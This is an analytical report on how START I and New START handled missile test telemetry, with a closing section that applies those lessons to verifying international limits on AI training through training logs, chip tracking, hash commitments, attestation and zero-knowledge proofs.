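The Protocol allowed encapsulation because a layer of charged particles, called a plasma, forms around a reentry vehicle as it enters the atmosphere and blocks its radio signals. A state could record the vehicle's measurements on board during this phase. Where possible, it had to broadcast the measurements made before and after this phase, as well as some of the recorded ones once the plasma had cleared. The other side could compare these broadcasts with the recovered tape to check that the tape was genuine. A state did not have to put a transmitter in a reentry vehicle just to make these broadcasts, and if it failed to recover the tape, it did not have to hand anything over.

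The American Minuteman II could encapsulate reentry vehicle measurements throughout its flight. Its designers had built it that way, and the article-by-article analysis says that changing such an old system would have been difficult and expensive.

A state could use encryption in two cases:

- on flights of "former and retired" types of missile, without a yearly limit;
- on no more than two flights a year of a single existing type.

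In both cases it could encrypt only telemetry about the front section or objects carried on that section, such as cameras and sensors. It could do so only after the front section or the object had separated from the dispensing mechanism, or from the final stage on a missile without one. It could never encrypt data about how the stages or the dispensing mechanism worked. This largely answered the fear that the Soviet Union would test modern upper stages on an exempt booster, because the telemetry from those stages would still be readable. The rule also resembled the exemption for separated payloads that the National Reconnaissance Office had requested.

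The official analysis gives no reason for the allowance of two flights a year, but it presumably gave each side some privacy for testing payload equipment. A state that wanted to use the allowance had to name the missile at least 30 days before the first encrypted flight and could not switch to another type until it had retired the first. The replacement also had to be a type that existed when START entered into force, so neither side could use the allowance for a new type. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the heaviest Soviet encryption had been on new missiles.

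### Playback equipment and confidentiality

American and Soviet engineers used different recorders, so a tape from one country would not necessarily play in the other. The Protocol gave each side the right to see the other's equipment demonstrated and to acquire it. The original treaty did not require either government to supply it free of charge, but a later annex did. The annex also required the supplier to install the equipment and confirm that it worked. The recipient paid for training, maintenance and spare parts.

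Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's role, agreed to supply two tape recorders, their cables and a demodulator, which recovers the data from the recorded signal. The United States agreed to supply a Metrum tape recorder and a device for reading time codes. It added a telemetry receiver, demodulators and other components for turning the playback into digital data "as a matter of goodwill." The United States also promised a Panasonic video cassette recorder and an RCA color monitor, so some American recordings evidently used ordinary video equipment.

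Neither government could pass the equipment or its manuals to outside states or to people without official duties under the treaty. Another annex barred each side from publishing the telemetry it received unless both agreed, but a government could still publish data from its own tests.

The ban on publication kept missile data from other countries and the press. Outside experts also could not use the tapes to check an accusation of cheating, as Pike and Rich might have wanted to do in the 1980s. But the ban did not reduce what the other government learned. The annex let each side give the data to officials who needed it for treaty work. It did not limit what those officials could conclude about engines or reliability, and no inspector could have enforced such a limit.

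### START I in operation

START I entered into force on December 5, 1994, more than three years after Bush and Gorbachev signed it, according to a State Department history. Brooks's request for early implementation had succeeded only in part. Each side said it would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from its ICBM and SLBM tests 120 days after signature, on November 28, 1991. According to the American analysis, this promise had no legal connection to the treaty. Equipment demonstrations also began early, under provisions that applied for 12 months at a time. The obligation to exchange tapes after each flight took effect only in 1994.

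The two sides used the years in between to solve practical problems. The United States asked for Russian playback equipment in January 1992, and Russia asked for American equipment that September. Each side also demonstrated equipment it had not shown before, the Americans in Washington in August 1992 and the Russians in Moscow in January 1993.

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission turned the results into amendments that filled gaps in the hurried text of 1991. It required tapes to come on reels that fit the other side's machines. A state could refer to interpretive data it had already supplied instead of resending it after every flight, but had to provide a complete set on request if anything had changed. The commission also allowed a state to end the acceleration profile when the missile stopped responding to control signals, as long as it said so. Without that rule, the two sides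 could have argued about whether a profile that ended early concealed a release or only a failure.

Under another amendment, a state still had to supply encrypted sections of tape but no longer had to describe their tracks or digital format in the summary. The commission later extended the deadline for tapes and data from 50 days to 65. An earlier copy of the Protocol from the Federation of American Scientists includes the change on encrypted sections but has the 50-day deadline, so the parties had worked under the 50-day deadline for some time, and at least one of them had probably found it hard to meet.

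The amendments show that the two governments could correct technical problems without reopening the treaty, which the Standing Consultative Commission had been unable to do for encryption. This was partly because either side could now complain about something specific, such as a missing track or an unreadable reel, without revealing what its satellites could intercept. The amendments do not state how many flights the exchange covered or how often a tape arrived late or incomplete.

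Both sides learned more from the telemetry than they needed to judge compliance. The Congressional Research Service reports that most analysts think the data gave each country a better understanding of the other's missiles, and that this may have eased suspicion and discouraged worst-case estimates. A state could therefore benefit from disclosing more than verification required, if its rival had been assuming something worse.

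Some of the extra information came from data that START specifically required. An analyst could calculate an engine's specific impulse from the acceleration profile alone if its thrust was steady, as in the earlier throw-weight example. The negotiators could withhold the scale for chamber pressure, but they could not provide accurate acceleration data and also conceal the engine's efficiency.

Analysts could also look for chamber pressure among the unlabeled channels by the method Brandwein had described, since the format data separated every measurement outside the reentry vehicle. The search was easier than it had been in 1964 because they now had a complete recording and an acceleration channel with a known scale. Data from inside the reentry vehicle, where each side kept some of its most sensitive secrets, remained harder to interpret because the two sides did not exchange the format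 of those data.

START I expired on December 5, 2009, ending the obligation to broadcast telemetry openly and exchange tapes. Each side kept the data it had received, and the Congressional Research Service expected that data to remain useful as long as the missiles of that period stayed in service.

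## New START: a limited yearly exchange, 2009 to 2026

When START I expired in December 2009, its replacement was still unfinished, partly because of telemetry. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in February 2010 that START's ban on encrypting test data was one of two especially contentious verification provisions. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in Prague on April 8, 2010, dropped the ban for most flights and reduced the exchange of recordings from nearly every test to a few a year at most. The two governments could do this because they no longer limited what telemetry measured.

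### Counting warheads instead of measuring missiles

New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It did not limit throw-weight, and each side could develop new types of missile, so it no longer mattered legally whether a missile was 5 percent heavier than its predecessor. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet issued on the day of the signing by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, therefore describes telemetry as "not needed to verify compliance."

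New START also changed how warheads were counted. It counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, whereas START I had assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. The missile in the earlier START example would have counted as at least 7 warheads under the rule that the United States had proposed. Under New START, a missile of the same type with 3 reentry vehicles counted as 3. Even a perfect recording of a test flight, which shows what the type can carry, can't be used to determine how many reentry vehicles are on another missile in a silo.

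The two sides used declarations and inspections to check how many warheads their missiles carried. Every six months, each side declared its total number of warheads and the number at each missile base. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many reentry vehicles each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and checked the number. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) gives a maximum of ten missiles a year. If a state had 300 deployed missiles and had secretly put extra warheads on 30 of them, ten missiles chosen at random would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the 30. The real odds would depend on how the state had spread the extra warheads among its bases.

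Inspections also revealed less than telemetry did, and negotiators had never found a way to limit telemetry as precisely. Before Russian inspectors viewed the front of an American Trident II missile, its crew fitted a cover so that the inspectors could count the reentry vehicles without seeing them in detail. Under an agreement in the same series as the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), the inspectors could check that the cover sat within three centimeters of its usual position. They could also use neutron detectors to confirm that a decoy or other uncounted object was not nuclear. From 2017, the inspecting side had to take home any detector that turned out to measure other kinds of radiation, such as gamma rays, which can reveal what a warhead is made of.

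However, counting the warheads actually loaded on missiles did not limit how many a state could add later. If the missile in the example carries 3 reentry vehicles but has room for 7, a force of 100 could take on another 400 warheads. To estimate this reserve on a new missile, the other side needs to know the missile's throw-weight, which telemetry would help calculate. The State Department was right that no limit in New START required telemetry, but the data still had military and diplomatic value.

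New START kept the ban on concealment that impedes verification, which had caused much trouble under SALT II. The ban now hardly affected telemetry, because neither side needed the data to check the new treaty's limits. Gromyko's 1978 position that telemetry was irrelevant to verification would have been correct for New START.

### Why Russia resisted

American negotiators initially wanted to keep an unlimited exchange. The Russian side saw no value in measures that did not verify a specific treaty provision, according to *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021), a study for the PIR Center in Moscow that draws on leaked American cables. The Russian military also resented START I's verification rules in general, including the permanent American monitoring of the missile plant at Votkinsk.

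An equal exchange would also have benefited the United States more than Russia. Russia was developing missiles such as the mobile RS-24, while the United States was still flying the Minuteman III and Trident II. Russian analysts had already received 15 years of American test recordings, so one more Minuteman tape would probably have taught them little. An RS-24 tape would have given American analysts detailed data on a missile that was entering service.

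Missile defense made the imbalance worse from Moscow's point of view. The United States was testing interceptors, and the Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear* notes that START I had not required it to share data from those tests. Interceptor designers want to know how long a missile's engines burn, how fast it is moving when they stop, and when it releases its payload. Telemetry from offensive missiles can supply much of this, so Russia would have been giving the United States data useful for shooting down Russian missiles without receiving comparable data on the interceptors.

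Semenov argues that the small number of exchanges in the final treaty prevents the United States from using them to improve missile defense. A small number alone gives little protection, because missiles of the same type burn in much the same way and one good recording can reveal a great deal. Russia's right to choose which flights to share protected it better, because it could withhold telemetry from its new missiles altogether.

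### The American case and the Moscow compromise

Officially, the United States kept an exchange to promote "openness and transparency." Semenov attributes the compromise to domestic politics, because the Senate regarded telemetry as an important confidence-building measure. The Senate's reporting requirement supports his explanation. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by a vote of 71 to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Although the treaty permitted most encryption, the Senate required a yearly report on how far either side had encrypted telemetry or impeded its collection, and on how useful the exchanges had been.

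American officials probably also wanted to learn what they could about the new Russian missiles, although the fact sheet does not give this as a reason. The Bush administration had treated telemetry as a way to build confidence before the Obama administration did. Semenov writes that it proposed replacing formal verification with confidence-building measures, including a telemetry exchange. Russia rejected that proposal too.

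In early 2010 access to Russian flight-test data was still the main verification issue, according to the Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue*. General James Jones, President Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began to settle it in January, when they agreed on language in Moscow with General Nikolai Makarov, the head of the Russian general staff. The American delegation in Geneva had drafted its own texts for the protocol and annex. In a secret cable of February 19, the US State Department (2010) instructed the delegation to keep strictly to the language agreed with Makarov.

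Newspapers meanwhile gave conflicting accounts of the deal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russia had agreed to share test data, while McClatchy Newspapers reported that the United States had agreed to let Russia encrypt data from new missiles. Both were largely right, because Russia would share data from some flights and could encrypt the rest. The final text did not distinguish between old and new missiles, but it let each side choose which flights' data to share, so Russia could keep the data from all its new missiles private.

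### How the yearly exchange worked

The treaty created the Bilateral Consultative Commission to handle questions about carrying it out. Early each year, the two delegations discussed the previous year's launches and agreed on how many flights to exchange data on, the same number for both sides, up to five. Each side then chose which of its own flights to disclose, and both handed over their data simultaneously through diplomatic channels within 60 days.

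The delegations originally had to hold this discussion within the first 65 days of the year, but in 2015 they extended the deadline to 120 days. A recording of a January launch could therefore arrive almost 18 months after the flight, while START I had allowed at most 65 days. The delay hardly mattered for a confidence-building measure, but it made the data less useful for following a missile under development.

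According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official American commentary, a state had to announce before launch the broadcast frequencies and modulation for any flight whose data it might disclose. It could not encrypt or jam the data that might go to the other side, or transmit them in a narrow beam. The other side could then record the broadcast and later check the official recording against its own. Announcing a flight did not commit the testing state to disclose its data, so the state could announce several flights and choose among them after seeing the results.

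A state could deny access to telemetry from all other flights by any method. If the delegations had agreed to exchange data from one flight and a state tested ten missiles that year, it could completely encrypt the data from the other nine. The commission could still discuss exchanging data from an encrypted flight, but neither side had to agree.

The exchange also excluded data from reentry vehicles and from other objects the missile carried into space or the upper atmosphere. The testing state could encrypt those data even on a flight it disclosed. START I had required the parties to share tapes of the broadcasts from reentry vehicles, though not the information needed to read them.

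In February 2012 the commission narrowed the exchange further. A recording had to begin when the first stage ignited and could end with the command to separate the dispensing mechanism, or one second after the missile went out of control if that happened first. It therefore omitted the maneuvers and releases that SALT II and START I had used to count warheads, as well as the wait before ignition, which analysts could have used to calibrate the accelerometer.

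Each recording came with a description of its digital format, much as under START I. The testing state could label most measurements with arbitrary designators, but the 2012 agreement required it to identify the separation command by name. Unlike START I, the annex did not require the acceleration profile or the conversion factors. Analysts again faced something like the problem Brandwein described in 1964, although they now had a clean digital recording and, for older missiles, the START I data for comparison.

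Each side also needed a way to play the other's recordings. Russia offered a playback device from an engineering center in St. Petersburg, and the United States offered one from a company in Silver Spring, Maryland. A state that received incomplete interpretive data had 180 days to complain.

### One flight a year

In the years with published decisions, 2012 to 2019, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's annual *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* provided for exchanging telemetry from one launch by each side, for a total of eight launches per country out of a possible 40. The first exchange covered launches from February 5, 2011, when the treaty entered into force, so neither side had to share telemetry from the 14 months between START I's expiration and that date.

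The published decisions stop in 2019. The pandemic interrupted the commission's meetings in 2020, and SIPRI reports that the two governments exchanged treaty information through ordinary diplomatic channels instead. They may have agreed on telemetry in the same way, but there is no published number for 2020, 2021 or 2022.

This happened because both sides had to agree on the number and the treaty set no minimum, so whichever side wanted to share less could hold the other to its figure. When the commission chose one flight in 2012, The Daily Signal, a Heritage Foundation outlet, called the decision a bad precedent and blamed American negotiators for giving in to Russian demands. The decision did become a precedent, since the number stayed at one for at least the next seven years. It is less certain that Russia had insisted on one flight, because the commission's discussions were confidential.

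A more serious objection was that a state, free to choose which flights to share, would hand over data from its oldest missile. American analysts already had START I tapes from the older Russian types, so another recording might show them little except how the missile was aging. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened, because the published decisions do not name the missiles and neither government could release the other's data without consent.

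The exchange was meant to provide transparency, and no treaty limit depended on it. If Russia chose to share telemetry from an old missile, the United States could still check every limit by the usual means, so New START's weak telemetry rules did not make its verification weak. But the exchange did not necessarily make Russian forces more transparent, since the treaty allowed each side to disclose whatever was least informative. A modest defense of the yearly exchange is that it kept compatible equipment and a working procedure in place, which the two governments could have expanded without negotiating from the beginning.

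### Suspension and the end of the exchange

In February 2021 the two governments extended New START for five years, to February 5, 2026, but inspections did not resume after the pandemic. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022. On February 28, 2023, it notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day. It said it would still respect the central limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said Russia was still bound by all its obligations.

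On June 1, 2023, the United States announced that it would no longer provide telemetry. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists this as one of four countermeasures, along with withholding treaty data, withholding notifications, and blocking Russian inspections. By the department's own account, the United States owed no telemetry, because the treaty required an exchange only after the commission had agreed on a number, and Russia refused to meet. The announcement therefore mostly confirmed that the exchange had already stopped, whereas a countermeasure normally means withholding something a state would otherwise owe. The United States continued to notify Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

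The State Department's report on 2024 found that no telemetry exchange took place that year either. The department accused Russia of failing to discuss and agree on how many launches the exchange would cover. The public report repeats the Senate's question about encryption but gives no information on whether Russia encrypted the telemetry from its tests.

The same report offers some evidence that telemetry was unnecessary for checking the limits. American officials could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads. They had high confidence that it had not gone far above the limit, but thought it might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. They attributed this uncertainty to the loss of inspections, declarations and notifications, and did not list telemetry as a cause.

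### After February 2026

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Two days later, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. There is little sign that the talks took place. An August 5 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), cites a source who said that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

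President Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). An agreement on those limits alone would not have restored the telemetry exchange. The administration wants a new treaty that includes China, which has less reason to accept limits. The Associated Press story *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (Brandon Sun, 2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States.

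Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). In December the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such talks, wrote that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

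Without a treaty, the United States and Russia are free to encrypt the telemetry from every missile test. The Arms Control Association has proposed that the nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Checking that promise would mainly require inspectors, but telemetry would become important again if the two governments tried to limit how many warheads a new missile could carry.

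## AI logs and telemetry as evidence for oversight

Companies that train AI models keep detailed training records, and a government that wanted to limit training would probably ask for some of them. Like missile telemetry, these records can contain a fact that an inspector needs alongside many that the owner wants to keep from rivals. No treaty yet limits AI training, so the evidence on how to handle the records comes mostly from research papers and a dispute over tracking AI chips.

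Mauricio Baker wrote *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and found no earlier study that looked closely at what nuclear verification could teach about AI. The study concludes that states could reduce the main obstacles to checking very large training runs (secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent) to levels they had already accepted in nuclear arms control. They would first need ways to inspect AI chips without exposing private data. One example is a chip that logs its own activity and reveals tampering.

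Baker discusses missile telemetry only briefly, describing START I's ban on hiding test data as a way to make fabricated data harder to report. Baker's optimism rests mostly on treaties with inspections, and Baker counts only one accusation of a serious secret violation under them. Baker gives less weight to agreements that relied on national technical means alone, because the disputes over them were ambiguous. But SALT II was one of these agreements, and it may be the closest parallel to an AI agreement in which one side holds the records and the other has to judge compliance from outside.

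### What the records contain

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The training log records the settings, the number of tokens and the "loss," a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Engineers watch the loss to see whether training is going well.

The chips also report on their own condition. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, keep further records for commercial reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these as chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. Once a model is in use, usage logs record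 what people ask it and what it answers.

| Record | Compliance question it could help answer | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | How much computation a run used | Model size, amount of data, training methods, rate of improvement |
| Chip telemetry | Whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one | How efficiently and how often the owner uses its chips |
| Cloud company records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | The customer's spending and the design of its cluster |
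| Power use of a building | Whether large-scale training is under way | The scale and rhythm of the operator's work |
| Usage logs | Whether required safeguards were working | Users' private questions and the developer's business |
| Model weights | Whether the model passes an agreed safety test | The model itself |

Missile telemetry has no counterpart to an AI model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips has a working model, while an engineer with a perfect recording of a missile flight still has to build the missile.

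*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that no large cluster of chips is hidden. A training log is useful mainly for the first two, because even an accurate and complete log of one run doesn't show whether there was a second run in another building.

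### An illustrative limit of 10^26 operations

A limit on computation is one of the simplest rules an AI treaty could contain. According to Rahman and Tajdari, an American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs that exceeded 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). The order did not forbid such runs, but the treaty in the following illustrative example does.

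The developer's log shows a model with 4×10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 3×10^13 training tokens (30 trillion). For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N for parameters and D for tokens, the total is

6 × N × D = 6 × (4×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 7.2×10^25 operations

The run used 72 percent of the permitted amount, so it complies. The inspector needs only the words "below the limit," but a rival who read the same log could learn much more:

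- Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8×10^11, which helps a rival estimate what it costs to serve customers.
- The developer used 75 tokens per parameter, a design choice that rivals could copy.
- If the log also lists 20,000 chips running for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, their theoretical maximum was 1.56×10^26. The developer therefore achieved about 46 percent efficiency.
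- The loss curve shows how much the model improved as training went on, so a rival could judge whether its own methods were better.

The inspector needs more than N and D, because the formula doesn't fit every training run. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If this one used a quarter, the total would be 1.8×10^25. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole prediction step would raise the total to 8 × N × D, or 9.6×10^25, just under the limit. The treaty would have to specify whether repeated operations count, and the inspector would need to know something about the model's design to apply that rule.

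A less detailed record would protect more secrets. The 20,000 chips ran for 43.2 million chip-hours, a figure that a cloud company would have in its billing records. At full efficiency the chips could have exceeded the limit, so chip-hours alone do not show that the developer complied. Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly achieve around 50 percent efficiency in training. If the two sides assumed that nobody did better, they would calculate that the run used at most 7.8×10^25 operations, and it would pass. But a developer that secretly reached 65 percent could exceed the limit, with 1.01×10^26 operations, and still pass.

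The total reveals far less than the numbers used to calculate it, because a figure of 7.2×10^25 would also fit a model with 200 billion parameters and 60 trillion tokens. Most of the excess disclosure therefore comes from sharing those numbers. Missile analysts could not avoid this, because they had to do the calculation themselves.

### Nvidia, China and the location of chips

The best-known dispute over chip telemetry is about tracking chips' location. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export controls. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips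 and shutting them down remotely as mature.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In an Nvidia blog post on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that the chips had kill switches or spyware. He distinguished such hidden functions from optional monitoring software that customers control.

In May 2025 members of Congress had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips to help prevent smuggling to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says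 Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview, Foster conceded that the representatives "never put anything in writing." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three chip security bills that might be added to the Senate's annual defense bill.

Nvidia's software has meanwhile moved in the direction the bill's sponsors wanted. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) notes that the software could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run tracking software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas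 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and estimates their location from server telemetry and communication delays. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join the monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

None of this is evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, because software that a company knowingly installs differs from a secret function in a chip, as Reber had argued. But the software is now mandatory for the newer cloud companies, and the Chinese regulator was right that people in Washington wanted exported chips to report their location. The new requirement also supports Foster's account, at least for tracking by software, though it does not show that the method would work against an owner determined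 to falsify the reports.

Communication delay is a fairly narrow kind of evidence. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a message within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The chip's owner cannot make the signal travel faster, so a prompt answer can show that the chip is near an approved site, as long as the inspector knows that the answer came from that chip. A slow answer proves little, since the owner may have delayed it or the network may have been busy.

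Server telemetry can reveal what chips are doing as well as where they are. If it includes the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, the recipient can probably tell whether the chips are training models. An owner who agreed to prove that its chips were in Singapore would then also disclose how it was using them.

In one respect, a Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips is in a weaker position than the Soviet Union was. Soviet engineers knew what their missiles were broadcasting because they had built the transmitters, whereas the company has to trust a foreign manufacturer's description of what data the chips send.

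### Showing the whole log to a few people

START I dealt with excess disclosure by restricting who could see the telemetry tapes. An AI agreement could likewise give full training logs to a small group of inspectors and forbid them to share anything.

Such an arrangement would be simple, and the inspectors could follow up anything odd. For example, if they noticed that a run had started from a partly trained model, they could ask how much computation had gone into that model. Inspectors who saw only a yes-or-no test result might never think to ask.

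But the inspectors would remember what they had read, and if they worked for a rival government, they might pass on a training method that the rival's companies could use within weeks. Knowledge of an efficient rocket engine takes much longer to exploit, because someone has to build the engine. Using inspectors from a neutral international agency would reduce this danger, but they would still have home countries and might later work for an AI company.

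Inspectors can benefit from direct access without seeing everything. Baker and colleagues suggest a supervised computer on which a developer's employees could check whether the developer had described their work accurately in its declarations. The inspector would learn only whether the employees objected. A loyal employee could lie, but the developer would have to rely on every employee who checked the declarations to do the same.

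### Allowing secrecy unless it impedes verification

An agreement could instead copy SALT II's rule and let developers withhold any part of a log unless doing so impeded verification. If the developer in the example withheld the parameter count, it could argue that the inspector still has the chip-hours and can clear the run by assuming 50 percent efficiency. The inspector could reply that 65 percent may be possible. Both positions would be reasonable, because whether the count is needed depends on what else the inspector knows. An omission that had been forbidden might be allowed if the inspector later installed a better power meter.

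AI inspectors would be able to name the data they needed more easily than American officials could. The officials feared that a list of telemetry channels would reveal what American receivers could intercept. An inspector working from a log the developer hands over has no secret receiver to protect, although intelligence agencies would probably be watching too. But if developers knew exactly which entries the inspector compared, they could prepare false entries that matched.

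For a limit on computation, a list of required entries would work better than the conditional rule. It could include the number of parameters used for each token, the number of tokens and any repeated calculations. The parties would have to update the list as training methods change, because one written for older methods could miss much of a new model's training. For example, developers now also train models by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and the simple formula leaves out the computation used to generate them.

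### Releasing only the answer

Anyone who played a START I telemetry tape got the whole recording. Software can instead read a complete AI log, calculate the total and report only whether it is below the limit. It is hard to convince an inspector who has not seen the log that the software read the right one and calculated correctly. Three techniques help, and each solves a different part of this problem.

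A cryptographic commitment lets an inspector detect later changes to a log. When the developer makes the log, it runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the inspector. Changing one digit of the log produces a completely different string, so if the developer later hands over an altered log, its hash will not match. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the log. For a short record, such as a single parameter count, the developer has to add a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise the inspector could hash every plausible count until one matched.

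Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, mention START as a model for agreements on AI and propose hashing all the data that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on the cables would compute the hashes and send only those to the inspector. A passive splitter in the fiber would let the operator confirm that the devices sent nothing else. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a closed facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting it.

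The hashes would protect an inspector against falsified records, much as their own recordings of the broadcast protected START I's analysts, but the hashes would not reveal the contents. The proposal is still a design, and it covers only traffic with the outside world. It would make the results of a secret training run hard to smuggle out, but it would not prevent the run.

Some processors can protect the calculation by running a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware also signs a statement of which software it loaded, which is called attestation. The two sides could approve a short program that reads the log and outputs yes or no, and the signature would show that this program had produced the answer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's current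 system encrypts the links between processors and withholds the keys until it has checked the attestation.

The companies that built this technology designed it mainly for customers who rent computers from someone else. An arms control inspector would face a harder opponent, a government that controls the building and can take chips apart. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that Nvidia's system is not guaranteed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to tap its internal connections. Relying on the signature also requires trusting the manufacturer, which would be awkward for China if the manufacturer were Nvidia. Flaws in a chip's design are often impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

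A lower-tech version of the same proposal is a small computing center that both sides would guard. The inspector would supply and run the computers, and the developer would control everything that left the building. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips with its secrets, since the inspector's computers could not send anything out without the developer's knowledge. But someone would have to build the center, and the developer would have to bring its most valuable files there.

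A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. It lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen proving that their income is under $30,000 without disclosing it. In the training example, the developer would commit to N and D, then prove that six times their product was less than 10^26. Roughly speaking, software turns the calculation into a set of equations, and the inspector tests random combinations of them, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Because the developer masks the numbers, the inspector would not learn whether the total was 7.2×10^25 or a tenth of that.

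Proving this one multiplication is easy, but proving that N and D describe a training run that actually took place is far harder, because the proof must cover every step of the run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training is long, often partly random and vastly more complex than a single use of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of a million steps would take more than 28 years to prove.

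Their own method tests the finished model rather than examining the training process. The developer commits to a model, the inspector then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. The developer cannot tune the model to the questions because it has to commit before seeing them. Proving the main calculations in a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The method could work well for a rule that requires models to pass a safety test. It would not help enforce a limit on computation, since two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts of training. It also makes the model's architecture public, and anyone who knows the architecture can calculate the parameter count.

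Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a good deal if the inspector can ask repeatedly. If the inspector first asked whether the total was below 5×10^25 and then halved the range with each question, ten answers would narrow the total to within about 10^23 operations. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the inspector could ask them. They would also need a procedure for failures, because a developer that received an unexplained "no" would want to show that the software had made a mistake and might have to open part of the log to do it.

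Baker and colleagues point out a further conflict over the test program. A developer that can read the inspector's tests can prepare for them, but one that can't has to worry that a test will extract secrets. They propose keeping the output so small, perhaps a single pass or fail, that a dishonest test could extract very little.

### Checking the log against the chips

All these techniques depend on an accurate log. A developer could commit to a false log, run it through an approved program and produce a valid proof that the false total was below the limit.

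Missile telemetry was harder to fake than AI logs are, because the other side could check it against radar and its own recordings of the signal. Like missile engineers, AI engineers need accurate data, but they don't have to broadcast it, so they can keep the true log and give the inspector a false one.
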